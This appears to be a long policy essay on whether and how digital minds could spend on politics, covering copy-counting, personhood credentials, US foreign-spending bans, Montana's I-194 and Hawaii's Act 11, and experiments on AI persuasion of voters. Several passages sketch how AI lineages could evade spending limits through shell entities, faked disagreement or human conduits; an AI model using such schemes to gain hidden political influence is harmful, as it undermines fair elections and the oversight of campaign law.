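*How to Count AIs* (Arbel 2026) describes two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties everything an AI system does to a human principal. It would be enough as long as digital minds are tools, since 10,000 donations by one person's systems would all count towards that person's limit. "Thick" identification distinguishes one AI agent from another, which a polity would need if digital minds could donate their own money.

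Arbel proposes "A-corps", companies that AI systems would run and that would own the computing power and other resources the systems need. Their controllers would have a strong incentive to share control only with systems that have the same goals, so each A-corp should act consistently and respond to legal penalties. Copies might also group themselves this way, but if each A-corp had its own contribution allowance, a lineage would gain more allowances by setting up 10,000 A-corps.

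### Credentials for distinct persons

Personhood credentials are digital tokens that would let people prove online that they are real people without revealing who they are. Each issuer, such as a government office, would give one to each person. In some designs, the holder's device uses a secret key to generate a different pseudonym for each purpose. The pseudonym for a given election is always the same, so officials would notice a second vote, but nobody could link that pseudonym to the holder's others.

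People mostly discuss these credentials as a way of telling humans from AI systems, but if digital minds were members, each of them would need one too. If a digital mind kept its secret key in its memory, copying the mind would also copy the key. All 10,000 copies would then generate the same pseudonym, and only the first copy's vote would count. The credential would unintentionally limit each lineage to one vote, and the copies might race to cast it.

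To let copies count separately, the issuer would have to give them new credentials and would need a rule for when a copy becomes a distinct person. Schwitzgebel discusses a similar question about death, which seems less tragic when a near-identical duplicate survives. The loss might depend on how different the two have become, or on how long each has lived independently. A rule based on time would be much easier to apply than one based on difference. But a lineage could satisfy the time rule by leaving its copies alone for the required period, even if they never came to disagree.

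Humans might also sell or lend their credentials, and a rich lineage could pay well for them. People without identity documents might never get credentials, and a government that controlled the issuer could deny them to its critics.

### Votes and money

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sebo suggests imagining that you might wake up as either a human or an AI system. You would want copies to have a way to earn a full vote, since you might be the 7,000th in a lineage, but you might also be a human, who would not want 10,000 copies to get full votes on the same day. A polity could partly satisfy both wishes by granting new digital members full votes after a waiting period, up to a fixed number each year. With a quota of 10,000 a year, though, it would take a century for all million copies in the example polity to get full votes.

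Making copies share a limit on political spending seems less unjust than making them share a vote. Giving a citizen only a fraction of a vote publicly ranks them below others, whereas a shared spending limit doesn't make anyone's vote count for less. Fair value also gives the polity a reason to set spending limits at whatever level keeps members' influence roughly equal. A lineage of copies might therefore share one spending allowance long after each copy had a full vote.

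A copy that disagreed with its lineage would need a way to leave the shared allowance, for example by proving that it had supported the lineage's opponents for several years. But a lineage might fake such disagreements by having some copies give $20 a year to opposing candidates until each qualified for its own $3,500 allowance.

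## Bans on political spending by foreign nationals

US federal law bars most foreign citizens from spending any money on elections. The Supreme Court, which rejects limits meant to make citizens' influence more equal, has let this ban stand. The justification for the ban is that a political community may reserve self-government for its members, regardless of how rich or poor outsiders are. A polity could try the same argument to ban political spending by digital minds that own property but are not members.

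### The federal ban

In *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission* (2011), the leading case on the ban, the US District Court for the District of Columbia recounts how Congress built it up over 36 years. In 1966 Congress stopped agents of foreign governments and organisations from giving money to candidates, and in 1974 it extended the rule to most foreign citizens. A Senate committee later found that foreigners had bought access to American officials during the 1996 campaign by giving to political parties. Congress responded in 2002 by banning independent expenditures and gifts to parties as well.

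52 U.S.C. 30121 now forbids foreign nationals to give money, directly or indirectly, in connection with any federal, state or local election, or to pay for advertising that supports or opposes a candidate. It also forbids anyone to ask for or accept such gifts. According to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the ban covers foreign governments, parties and companies as well as individuals, but not dual citizens of the United States or permanent residents (green card holders). A permanent resident may therefore give a Senate candidate $3,500 per election but can't vote for them.

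### Reserving self-government for members

Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer working in New York on a temporary visa, wanted to give money to three candidates and hand out flyers for President Obama in Central Park. Asenath Steiman, a doctor with Canadian and Israeli citizenship, wanted to support Republicans. The ban made all of this illegal, so they sued. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, wrote the opinion that rejected their claim. He reasoned as follows:

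1. The Supreme Court lets governments exclude foreign citizens from activities closely tied to democratic self-government. It has applied this principle to voting and jury service, and even to working as a police officer, probation officer or public school teacher.
2. Paying for election campaigns is at least as close to self-government as teaching in a school.
3. The government therefore has a compelling interest in keeping foreign citizens out of campaign finance, and a ban on their spending serves that interest directly.

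The plaintiffs argued in their brief (Jones Day 2011) that political speech, such as Bluman handing out flyers, is not a form of self-government and so cannot be limited to citizens. Kavanaugh answered that spending meant to influence an election is both speech and participation in self-government.

The plaintiffs also pointed out that children, American companies and citizens of other states may spend money on elections in which they cannot vote. Kavanaugh replied that all of these belong to the American political community, and that Congress was trying to exclude people outside that community rather than everyone who cannot vote. On this view, the right to spend comes with membership, whether or not the member can vote.

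*Citizens United* had held a year earlier that government may not restrict political speech because the speaker is a corporation. Kavanaugh thought the two rulings compatible, because his case raised the prior question of who belongs to the community. He could uphold the ban on both contributions and independent expenditures because the distinction between them depends on the risk of corruption, and the ban was meant to prevent foreign influence. Under his reasoning, a rich digital mind that was not a member of the community would have no defence against such a ban, even if it corrupted no one.

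The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2012 without an opinion, which endorses the result but not necessarily the reasoning. *Contextualizing Corruption*, a law review article, calls the decision's foundations "shaky" because it relies on cases from a more xenophobic age and is in tension with *Citizens United*. The tension is real, because if speech helps voters whatever its source, a New Yorker can learn as much from a Canadian's flyer as from an American's. The two rulings are consistent only if citizens' claim to govern themselves outweighs their interest in hearing from outsiders. Rawls's argument that public debate has limited room could support that claim against a billionaire, but Bluman's flyers would hardly have crowded anyone out.

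### Issue advertisements and ballot measures

Kavanaugh read the ban as excluding issue advocacy, meaning speech about policy that doesn't urge people to vote for or against a particular candidate. An advertisement that doesn't explicitly urge a vote is still banned if the only reasonable way to read it is as urging one. Campaign Legal Center's *Kavanaugh Decision Created Opening for Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections* objects that this reading lets foreign governments secretly spend millions by choosing their words carefully.

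The FEC has also decided that the federal ban does not apply to ballot measures, as the law firm Akin Gump explains in *Sixth Circuit Upholds Ohio Ban on Political Contributions by Green Card Holders*. Blaze Media's opinion column *Foreign money is pouring into ballot battles. Half the states aren't ready* (2026) counts 25 states that have passed full or partial bans of their own. Its main example is the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss, who gave $243 million to the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a left-wing nonprofit that spent more than $130 million on ballot issues. Because the fund mixes its donors' money, these figures don't show that Wyss's money paid for any particular campaign. According to Ballot Access News (2026), the US House of Representatives unanimously passed a bill in July 2026 that would keep people without legal residence in the country from funding ballot campaigns.

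If the example polity copied the federal ban and then held a referendum on a wealth cap, these gaps would let the 100 digital minds spend as much as they liked to oppose the cap.

### Ohio and Kansas

In 2024 Ohio banned foreign nationals from spending on candidates or ballot measures. Republican legislators added permanent residents to the ban over the objections of others in their party, according to the Herald-Star's *Ohio's law to ban foreign money stands* (2025). District Judge Michael Watson blocked the law, reasoning that people who may serve in the armed forces should also be able to make political contributions.

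In *OPAWL—Building AAPI Feminist Leadership v. Yost* (2025), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the district court's order by two votes to one. The majority thought Ohio would probably win on the claim about permanent residents, but left the broader question of ballot spending by all foreign nationals to the district court. In a separate opinion, the two majority judges admitted that the Supreme Court's precedents did not clearly settle the question, because the Court has sometimes applied its strictest test for limits on speech rigorously and sometimes loosely. They found the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment easier to apply, because the clause they thought should protect free speech against the states mentions only "citizens".

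Judge Mathis dissented. He accepted that Ohio could keep foreign money out of its elections, but said the state had no evidence that permanent residents' money did any harm. As far as he knew, no other state had barred them from political spending. His objection is strong because Ohio's law is also inconsistent. It lets an American company with foreign owners spend corporate money on elections, but doesn't let a nonprofit spend a permanent resident's donation on them.

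To block indirect foreign funding, Kansas's 2025 law on constitutional amendment campaigns also bans money from donors who accept foreign funds. Donors must certify that they haven't received more than $100,000 from foreign nationals in the previous four years. An abortion rights group sued, arguing that the law would silence more Americans than foreigners. HPPR's *Federal judge denies Kansas officials' attempt to toss challenge to ballot advocacy* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss the case in February 2026.

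### Companies with foreign shareholders

Two states tried to restrict political spending by American companies with foreign shareholders. One of them, Minnesota, passed a law in 2023 barring election spending by any company in which one foreign investor held at least 1% of the shares or several together held at least 5%. A federal judge blocked the law before it took effect.

Maine's voters approved a narrower law the same year. According to the Maine Ethics Commission, it bars spending on the state's elections and referendums by foreign governments and by any company in which a foreign government, or a firm mostly owned by one, holds at least 5% or takes part in decisions on election spending. A federal appeals court upheld a preliminary order against the law in 2025, according to Casemine's *First Circuit Invalidates Maine's "5% Foreign-Ownership" Election-Spending Ban*. A year later a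 district judge permanently blocked important parts of it, as Erikson (2026) reports in *Free Speech For People's Statement on the Federal District Court of Maine's Decision*.

The main difficulty was the 5% rule, which could bar a company from political spending even if Americans owned the other 95%. But a rich digital mind could easily avoid a higher threshold. If the threshold were 50%, the mind could hold 49% of a company, which is often enough to control it when the other shareholders are small and scattered.

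### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada also ties political giving to status, allowing only citizens and permanent residents to give money to federal parties and candidates. In the United Kingdom, a party may accept more than £500 from an individual only if that person is on the electoral register, which is open to Irish and Commonwealth citizens who live in the country. If Bluman had moved to London instead of New York, he could have voted and donated. But British law has also long accepted gifts from companies that are registered and do business in the country, including subsidiaries of foreign firms, so the register doesn't keep out all foreign money.

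### Digital minds as outsiders

A ban of this kind would suit a polity whose digital minds own property but are not members. If everyone in the example polity planned to spend 1% of their wealth on elections, the ban would cut the digital minds' spending from $1 billion to nothing without taking any of their property. It would not require a court to accept the equality rationale, find any corruption or decide whether digital minds are conscious. It would also bar a poor digital mind from giving $5, because its rationale does not depend on wealth.

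Part of Kavanaugh's argument would not carry over to digital minds. He said that temporary residents are primarily loyal to other countries, whose interests may compete with those of the United States. A digital mind created in the polity might have no other country. It might be loyal to the company that trained it or to copies of itself abroad, but a legislature would have to show this rather than infer it from foreign citizenship.

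The remaining argument is that a community may define itself, but this argument is only as strong as the case for the community's membership rule. Otherwise a legislature could refuse to admit any group and then use its exclusion to justify silencing it. Foreign citizens are usually members of another community, while digital minds may not be members of any.

If the polity admitted digital minds as members, the reason for the ban would no longer apply to them, and they could spend on politics within any limits that applied to everyone. New copies still waiting for the right to vote would be a difficult case. Kavanaugh's reasoning would let them spend if the polity regarded them as members too young to vote, like children, but not if it regarded them as visitors.

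Kavanaugh counted American corporations as members of the political community, and described the groups he meant as citizens or "entities made up of such citizens". A company with no human members, of the kind Bayern described, isn't made up of citizens. But Kavanaugh did not decide when a company counts as foreign, and a digital mind might argue that a company founded under American law is an American speaker, whoever runs it.

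### Between member and outsider

Permanent residents have an intermediate status in American law, and the details depend on the state:

| Status | Vote in federal elections | Spend on candidates | Spend on ballot measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent resident | No | Yes, except in Ohio's state elections | Yes, except in Ohio |
| Other foreign national | No | No | Depends on the state |

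Kavanaugh reasoned that Congress could treat permanent residents more like citizens because they have a long-term stake in the country and share obligations such as eligibility for military service. He left open whether Congress could ban their spending too, but said a ban would raise substantial questions.

A polity could create a similar status for digital minds that had lived under its laws for some years, paid taxes and could not easily leave. But the American version, which lets permanent residents spend but not vote, would give rich digital minds far too much influence. In the example polity, 100 extra votes among a million would almost never change a result, while $10 million from each digital mind could have a large effect. An intermediate status would protect fair value better if it gave digital minds the vote first, along with the same small spending allowance as everyone else.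 New Zealand partly follows this approach, since permanent residents can vote in national elections after living there for a year.

### A permanent lack of voice

Suppose a digital mind has lived in the example polity for forty years. It obeys the law, and it and the other digital minds pay half of the government's $10 billion in revenue, yet it can never become a member or support a candidate who would change this. About 90,000 of Ohio's roughly 160,000 permanent residents could apply for citizenship, so many of them could escape the state's ban, but a digital mind could not if the law permanently denied it personhood. This arrangement would violate the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone bound by the laws, if the mind could understand the law and judge its legitimacy.

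A defender of the ban could reply that the membership rule is what is unjust, and that letting outsiders spend money would not correct it. Spending would give a rich excluded mind enormous influence and a poor one almost none, although both suffer the same injustice. Under a ban like the American one, both could still publish arguments for admitting digital minds, as long as they didn't tell people which candidate to vote for.

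The reply is convincing against unlimited spending, but less so against a small allowance. People who lack the vote have sometimes won it partly by campaigning in elections. In 1918 American suffragists worked to defeat senators who opposed votes for women, including John Weeks of Massachusetts, who lost his seat even though women there could not yet vote. Those women were citizens, so Kavanaugh would have counted them as members. A ban on spending by digital minds is therefore easiest to defend if it comes with a way of earning membership.

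### Conduits, hidden sources and advice

Even a justified ban may be hard to enforce. Under an FEC advisory opinion, campaigns should take only "minimally intrusive" steps to check donors' nationality, and a foreign-sounding surname is not by itself a reason to ask. A digital mind could pass its money through human donors or a chain of nonprofits, much as companies already do. In 2019 the parent company of Arizona's largest electricity supplier admitted giving $9.4 million to two groups to influence elections, including the 2014 race for the commission that sets the supplier's prices.

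Arizona's voters have since required groups that spend more than $50,000 on a statewide race to trace donations of $5,000 or more to their original source. A federal appeals court upheld the law, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Appeals court upholds Arizona's anti-dark-money law*. Courts may not uphold tracing rules that reach further into issue advocacy. In November 2026, 81% of Michigan's voters approved a law requiring groups to disclose their finances if their issue advertisements mentioned a candidate. On 2 December a judge suspended that requirement for 28 days because it seemed to cover almost anyone who discussed policy, as Michigan Public's *Federal judge suspends part of Michigan 'money out of politics' law* (2026) reports.

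Tracing could also miss people who support a digital mind's cause for reasons of their own. If a digital mind employed 5,000 people in a business that a wealth cap would close, the employees might each give $1,000 from their wages to candidates who opposed the cap. These donations would be legal and would total $5 million.

Advice would be even harder to regulate. Under federal rules, a foreign national may not take part in a company's or committee's decisions about election spending. If a polity extended this rule to non-member digital minds, a campaign manager who asked one where to advertise might be breaking the law. If digital minds are instruments, the law would naturally treat the decision as the human's. That seems right if Ruth asks an AI system for three ways to save the hospital and picks one, but wrong if she tells the system to spend $1 million a year on politics however it thinks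 best and never checks what it does.

A rule could depend on who really made the decision, but officials would then have to read people's conversations with their AI systems. A rule that depended only on whose money was spent would be much simpler, and would count every dollar as Ruth's. But if 100,000 humans in the example polity each spent $1,000 on the same system's advice, that system would direct $100 million without owning anything.

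## Withholding the power to spend on politics from artificial persons

Montana and Hawaii are trying to keep companies' money out of elections by changing the legal powers companies have. Montana's voters approved Initiative 194 (I-194) on 3 November 2026 with about 65% of the vote, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Hawaii's governor signed a similar law, Act 11, on 14 May 2026 (Office of the Governor of Hawaii, 2026), and it is due to take effect on 1 July 2027. Both laws apply to artificial persons, which are entities such as corporations that can own property, make contracts and sue only because a law lets them. A digital mind that got its legal rights from a statute might also be an artificial person.

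### Powers and rights

Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, worked out the theory behind both laws. "It's not regulation; it's redefinition," he said in CounterPunch's *It’s Possible to End Corporate Influence on Politics* (2026). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. States create corporations and may change their powers at any time.
2. A constitutional right protects the use of powers that someone already has. It does not supply new ones.
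3. The corporation in *Citizens United* already had broad powers under Virginia law, so the Supreme Court never asked whether a state must grant the power to spend on politics.
4. A state that does not grant that power therefore violates no right.

A company can't marry, and nobody thinks this infringes its freedom. Hawaii's company law used to give every corporation "the same powers as an individual" to do whatever its business required. The Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* (2026), enacted as Act 11, adds an exception for elections and ballot measures.

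*Hawaii's New Law on Corporate Donations Is a Model for US States*, published by Bloomberg Government, says that no known court decision obliges a state to grant political spending power. But Moore, one of the law's supporters, says that nobody has litigated the question, so the lack of a ruling is weak evidence for either side.

The second step causes the most trouble because it seems to justify too much. If rights never limit which powers a state grants, a state could withhold from newspaper companies the power to criticise the governor, or from incorporated churches the power to hold services. Both laws exempt news and commentary, but on this reasoning the legislature could repeal the exemption. Moore's supporters could reply that a state may withhold a power only on neutral terms. But that would concede that the First Amendment limits grants of power, and they would have to explain why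 it lets a state withhold the power to spend on politics.

### The wording of the two laws

The full text of I-194 appears in the Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)*.

| | Montana's I-194 | Hawaii's Act 11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who lacks the power | Any entity that owes its existence, legal status or limited liability to Montana law | Corporations, nonprofits, partnerships, limited liability companies (LLCs), cooperatives and credit unions, mostly through separate amendments for each type |
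| What they cannot do | Pay or give anything of value to support or oppose a candidate, party, political committee or certified ballot question | The same |
| Who and what is exempt | Individuals, political committees, public bodies, news and commentary | The same |
| Penalty | Loss of limited liability and other privileges until the entity surrenders everything it spent and certifies that it will comply | Anything from a temporary suspension of business to dissolution |

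Both laws cover companies from other states that do business or hold property locally. They also treat any outside company that finances political spending in the state as doing business there, so a Delaware company can't avoid them by staying in Delaware. But I-194 removes only the privileges that Montana grants, and a Delaware company would keep its limited liability under Delaware law.

Hawaii's entire Act lapses if a final judgment strikes down any part of its rule for out-of-state companies. Presumably legislators didn't want to bar local businesses from political spending while mainland ones could continue.

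I-194 also makes any forbidden payment void from the start, so it creates no enforceable rights. A television station that sold a company an election advertisement might be unable to collect the bill, which would give the station a reason to check who was buying.

### The First Amendment objection

Montana had already banned corporate spending on elections in 1912, because the mine owners known as the Copper Kings had long dominated the state (Thomas, *Montana Passes Trio of Ballot Issues*). The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2012 by 5 votes to 4, relying on *Citizens United* (KPAX, *Supporters submit proposed ballot measure to cut off corporate political spending*). Later that year Montanans adopted a policy that corporations have no constitutional rights "because they are not human beings" (Ballotpedia, *Montana Corporate Contributions Initiative, I-166 (2012)*). A state cannot decide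 who holds rights under the federal constitution, so the policy changed little. I-194 avoids the question of rights by addressing only corporations' powers.

Opponents answer that a corporation is a group of people, who don't lose their rights by acting together. Before Hawaii's law passed, the state's Department of the Attorney General reminded legislators in its *Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026) that *Citizens United* protected corporate speech because corporations are associations of citizens. Christopher Han, a deputy attorney general, told a House committee that the bill was probably unconstitutional, according to Honolulu Civil Beat's *Can Hawaii Deliver All of America From Citizens United* (2026). In *Citizens United*, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), itself a nonprofit corporation, had urged the justices to strike down the federal ban on corporate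 election broadcasts.

The law firm Holtzman Vogel's *Montana Adopts Ballot Initiative to Ban Corporate Election Spending* says that I-194 conflicts with *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti*, the 1978 Supreme Court decision that protected corporate spending on ballot questions.

Opponents could also use the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, under which government may not make a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right. I-194 is open to this objection because it describes the lack of spending power as "a condition of state-conferred legal status". The law professor Daniel Greenwood says in Bloomberg Government's *Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United* that nobody he knows understands where the courts draw the line. Floyd Abrams, who helped win *Citizens United*, suggests that courts could skip the doctrine and hold that the law directly infringes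 speech.

For the fair value of political liberties, the most important objection is that people with little money need to pool it. Reason's *Hawaii's end run around ‘Citizens United’ faces a First Amendment roadblock* (2026) objects that neighbours could no longer fund a ballot campaign through a nonprofit. If Montana's rules applied to the hospital, Ruth could still buy the back page of the paper with her own money, though not with her building firm's. Ellen and 200 of her colleagues could not pay for a reply through a patients' association or a union. Both laws would let them form a political committee to pay for it, but they would have to register the committee and report its finances, which is the sort of paperwork Ruth could pay someone to do.

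### The lawsuits

By mid-November 2026 no court had blocked either law. The Grassroot Institute of Hawaii, a think tank, sued over Act 11 in June, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce announced a second suit in September (*U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights*, 2026). Federal judge Leslie Kobayashi has both cases. She heard the Grassroot Institute's request for a temporary block on 13 October and decided to rule on the Chamber's request without a hearing, according to *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026), a page run by supporters of the law.

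Hawaii's defence of the law may also depend on who is attorney general. The governor is replacing the current one, and Fukumoto (2026), in *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, urged state senators to ask the nominee, Matthew Dvonch, where he stands on the law.

Four conservative organisations and the Montana Republican party sued to overturn the Montana Plan, a ballot initiative, at 11:15 on election night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result (Mabie 2026, *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge*). The case, *Frontier Institute v. Knudsen*, is before Judge William Mercer (Winger 2026, *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative*). The party isn't a corporation, but it relies on corporate money for its independent spending.

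In *Lawsuit challenges newly passed initiative to limit corporations' political spending*, Hansen reports that Kendall Cotton, who runs the Frontier Institute, fears a nonprofit could lose its legal status for posting an opinion on Facebook about a local tax levy. The post is free, but staff time might count as something "of value", and the initiative, I-194, doesn't settle this.

Moore thinks the dispute could reach the Supreme Court. Akintola writes in *Lawsuit Challenges Montana's New Ban on Corporate, Union, and Nonprofit Spending* that legislators in at least 15 other states have considered similar bills.

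### Rich individuals

Neither law limits how much of their own money people can spend on politics. Moore expects every dollar in Hawaii's elections to come from "an individual human being", but those individuals could include billionaires such as Elon Musk. Even the law's supporters in Bloomberg Government concede that wealthy people can keep spending without limit.

Jeff Mangan, who led the Montana campaign, thinks many donors will give less once voters can see their names. Brendan Glavin of OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, replies in MTPR's *'Montana Plan' ballot initiative aims to end dark money spending in Montana* (2026) that plenty of millionaires and billionaires don't mind being named. The laws would do more about groups that route money through companies, as Leading the Future did, than about donors like Musk, who doesn't mind being named.

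Suppose the example polity adopts I-194 and everyone plans to spend 1% of their wealth on politics. If 100 humans own the digital minds and their $100 billion, they can spend $1 billion as individuals. If the digital minds own the money and the law counts them as artificial persons, they can spend nothing. The law could therefore do a great deal about inequality between humans and digital minds, even if it does little about inequality among humans.

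### A digital mind created by statute

A legislature could give digital minds the rights to contract, own property and sue that Salib and Goldstein propose, but not the power to spend on elections. Salib and Goldstein would punish an AI for breaking a promise to stay out of politics. The Montana approach would instead void the payment and let the state demand the full sum, whether or not the spending had worked. But an advertisement can change votes before anyone discovers who paid for it.

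I-194 would probably already cover such a digital mind, though it wasn't drafted for that purpose. The initiative defines an artificial person as any entity whose "existence, legal status, or limited liability shield" comes from Montana law, which would include a digital mind granted legal personality by a Montana statute. A digital mind granted personality by another state would be covered as soon as it financed a campaign in Montana.

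The law would also apply to a company that has no members and follows a program's decisions, as in Bayern's scheme, because such a company is an LLC no matter who controls it. I-194 would not cover an AI system with no legal status, and the rules for its owner would apply instead.

Hawaii's law would extend less easily to a new kind of legal person. One section applies the law to all entities organised under state law, but the limits sit mainly in the chapters on particular kinds of company. A legislature that created a new kind of legal person would be wise to write the limit into the chapter governing it as well.

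I-194 exempts "natural persons acting solely in an individual capacity" without defining a natural person. Lawyers ordinarily use the term for human beings. An emulation of a dead Montanan's brain might claim to be the same natural person as the Montanan, and nothing in the text would help a court decide.

The penalties would need rethinking for digital minds. A company that loses limited liability exposes its owners to its debts, but a digital mind with $1 billion and no debts might hardly notice the loss. Losing perpetual duration, another privilege on the list, would matter little to a program that will keep running anyway. Hawaii's strongest penalty, dissolution, could be far too harsh. When a company dissolves, its owners take what is left after its debts, but a digital mind that lost its legal personality would lose its property and its right to sue anyone who harmed it.

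Under either law, a rich digital mind could still lobby on ordinary bills. It could also campaign through a newspaper it owned, because both laws exempt news organisations unless a party, candidate or political committee owns or controls them.

### Claims that don't come from the state

The theory assumes that the state creates artificial persons and owes them only what it grants. I-194 describes them as existing "only by virtue of powers affirmatively extended by the state". That is roughly true of a corporation, which would vanish if the state repealed its corporation laws. But a digital mind would keep running if the state withdrew the legal personality it had granted, because a developer would have created the mind.

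If a digital mind had moral standing, its claim to political rights wouldn't depend on the state's grant of legal personhood. For much of the nineteenth century, most married women in Britain and the United States could own little or nothing in their own names, until legislatures changed the law. In a sense those statutes created the women's capacity to own property and make contracts, but few people would now accept that a legislature could therefore have required wives to stay out of politics permanently in return. The women already had a claim both to that capacity and to a part in politics, and the law had failed to recognise it.

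The Montana theory would fail in the same way for a digital mind with Rawls's two moral powers. If such a mind were a member of the demos, the guarantee of fair value would cover it, and a complete ban on its political spending would break that guarantee unless humans faced the same ban. A low limit on everyone's political spending would protect humans without singling out the digital mind.

The theory is much stronger for digital minds that own property but have no good claim to membership. The best legal objection to I-194 is that it silences the citizens behind a corporation. That objection does not apply to a digital mind that owns itself, because there are no citizens behind it. Opponents would have to rely on the other main argument in *Citizens United*, that the public has an interest in hearing speech whatever its source. A court that took that interest seriously would have to decide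 whether an AI system's output counts as speech.

### AI output as speech

The first prominent ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its characters, killed himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway, of a federal district court in Florida, let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why a language model's words should count. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision, and it does not bind other judges.

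Conway drew on a question that Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised but not answered a year earlier in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about social media platforms. Barrett asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove hateful posts and the tool decides which posts are hateful.

Courts have had less difficulty when a person uses AI to produce their own speech. In 2024 Christopher Kohls published a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of her voice, then challenged a California law against deceptive election material. A federal judge blocked most of the law and treated the video as Kohls's speech.

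The legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that AI output deserves protection even though AI programs have no rights, because their makers have a right to speak through them and their users have a right to speak and to listen. Users would keep this right to listen even if nobody had chosen the words. That right would give a voter some claim to read what a digital mind writes about the wealth cap, but it's harder to see why it would oblige a state to let the mind spend $10 million distributing its writing.

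An instrument's output is harder to classify when its owner has stopped paying attention. If Ruth gives an AI system $1 million a year to spend on politics and never looks at the results, Barrett's question applies to every advertisement it writes. I-194 would still treat the spending as Ruth's own if the money came from her personal account, but the payments would be void if it came from her building firm.

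## How far AI systems can persuade and lobby

Limits on political spending restrain only people who have to buy influence. A digital mind that could win voters over by talking to them, or draft bills faster than any team of lobbyists, might gain far more influence than a human who spent the same amount. Since 2024, researchers have measured how well AI systems persuade people in experiments with more than 100,000 participants. They know much less about how well AI systems draft bills. In the persuasion experiments, humans chose what the AI systems argued for, so the results show what the owners of such systems could do. A digital mind with the same skills and its own aims could presumably do the same.

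### Conversations with voters

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, December 2025) tested chatbots before three national elections. In the American experiment, 2,306 citizens talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and rated the candidates on a 100-point scale. The researchers told participants in advance that they would be talking to an AI. The median conversation lasted about six minutes, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Chatbots for Harris moved Trump's supporters nearly 4 points towards her, and chatbots for Trump moved Harris's supporters 2.3 points towards him. These shifts are small, but larger than video advertisements usually produce.

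In the same team's experiments with about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, chatbots moved supporters of the opposing side by up to 10 points. David Rand, a senior author, told AFP that about one respondent in ten in Canada and Poland changed how they said they would vote, as did about one in 25 in the United States (The Straits Times' *AI chatbots can influence voters, studies show*). He added that intending to vote a certain way isn't the same as doing so. About a third of the American effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues also found large effects on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, probably because few people had firm views on it. Voters facing their first referendum on a wealth cap might be similarly easy to persuade.

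*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model. Among participants from the first experiment who were contacted a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

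### Against champions and canvassers

It is fairly easy to be more persuasive than a written message. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with increasingly skilled human persuaders. The experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether their partner was human. The first three experiments were about ten British policy questions, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

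| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 random members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Chose the issues, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
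| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | Instructions to argue with facts | About 13 points |

The debaters had good reason to try, since the best four would win between £250 and £1,000. The coaching tool showed them which of their past conversations had worked and what the AI would have written at any point in them. With it they improved by only 1 point, which could have been chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the AI's average.

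In a fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either an AI system or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, most of them ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

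### Where the advantage comes from

The AI systems won mainly because they wrote more. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and reply length, it did as well as the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the persuaders, human and AI, those who made more claims changed more minds.

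The 2025 experiments had already pointed to information, and they separated its effect from those of model size, training and tailoring.

| Change to the AI system | Gain in persuasion |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 points |
| Picking the best of 12 or more possible replies (open models) | 2.3 points |
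| Telling it to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Tailoring its arguments to the individual | 0.4 points |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's opinion most, and used its predictions to choose replies. This raised the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

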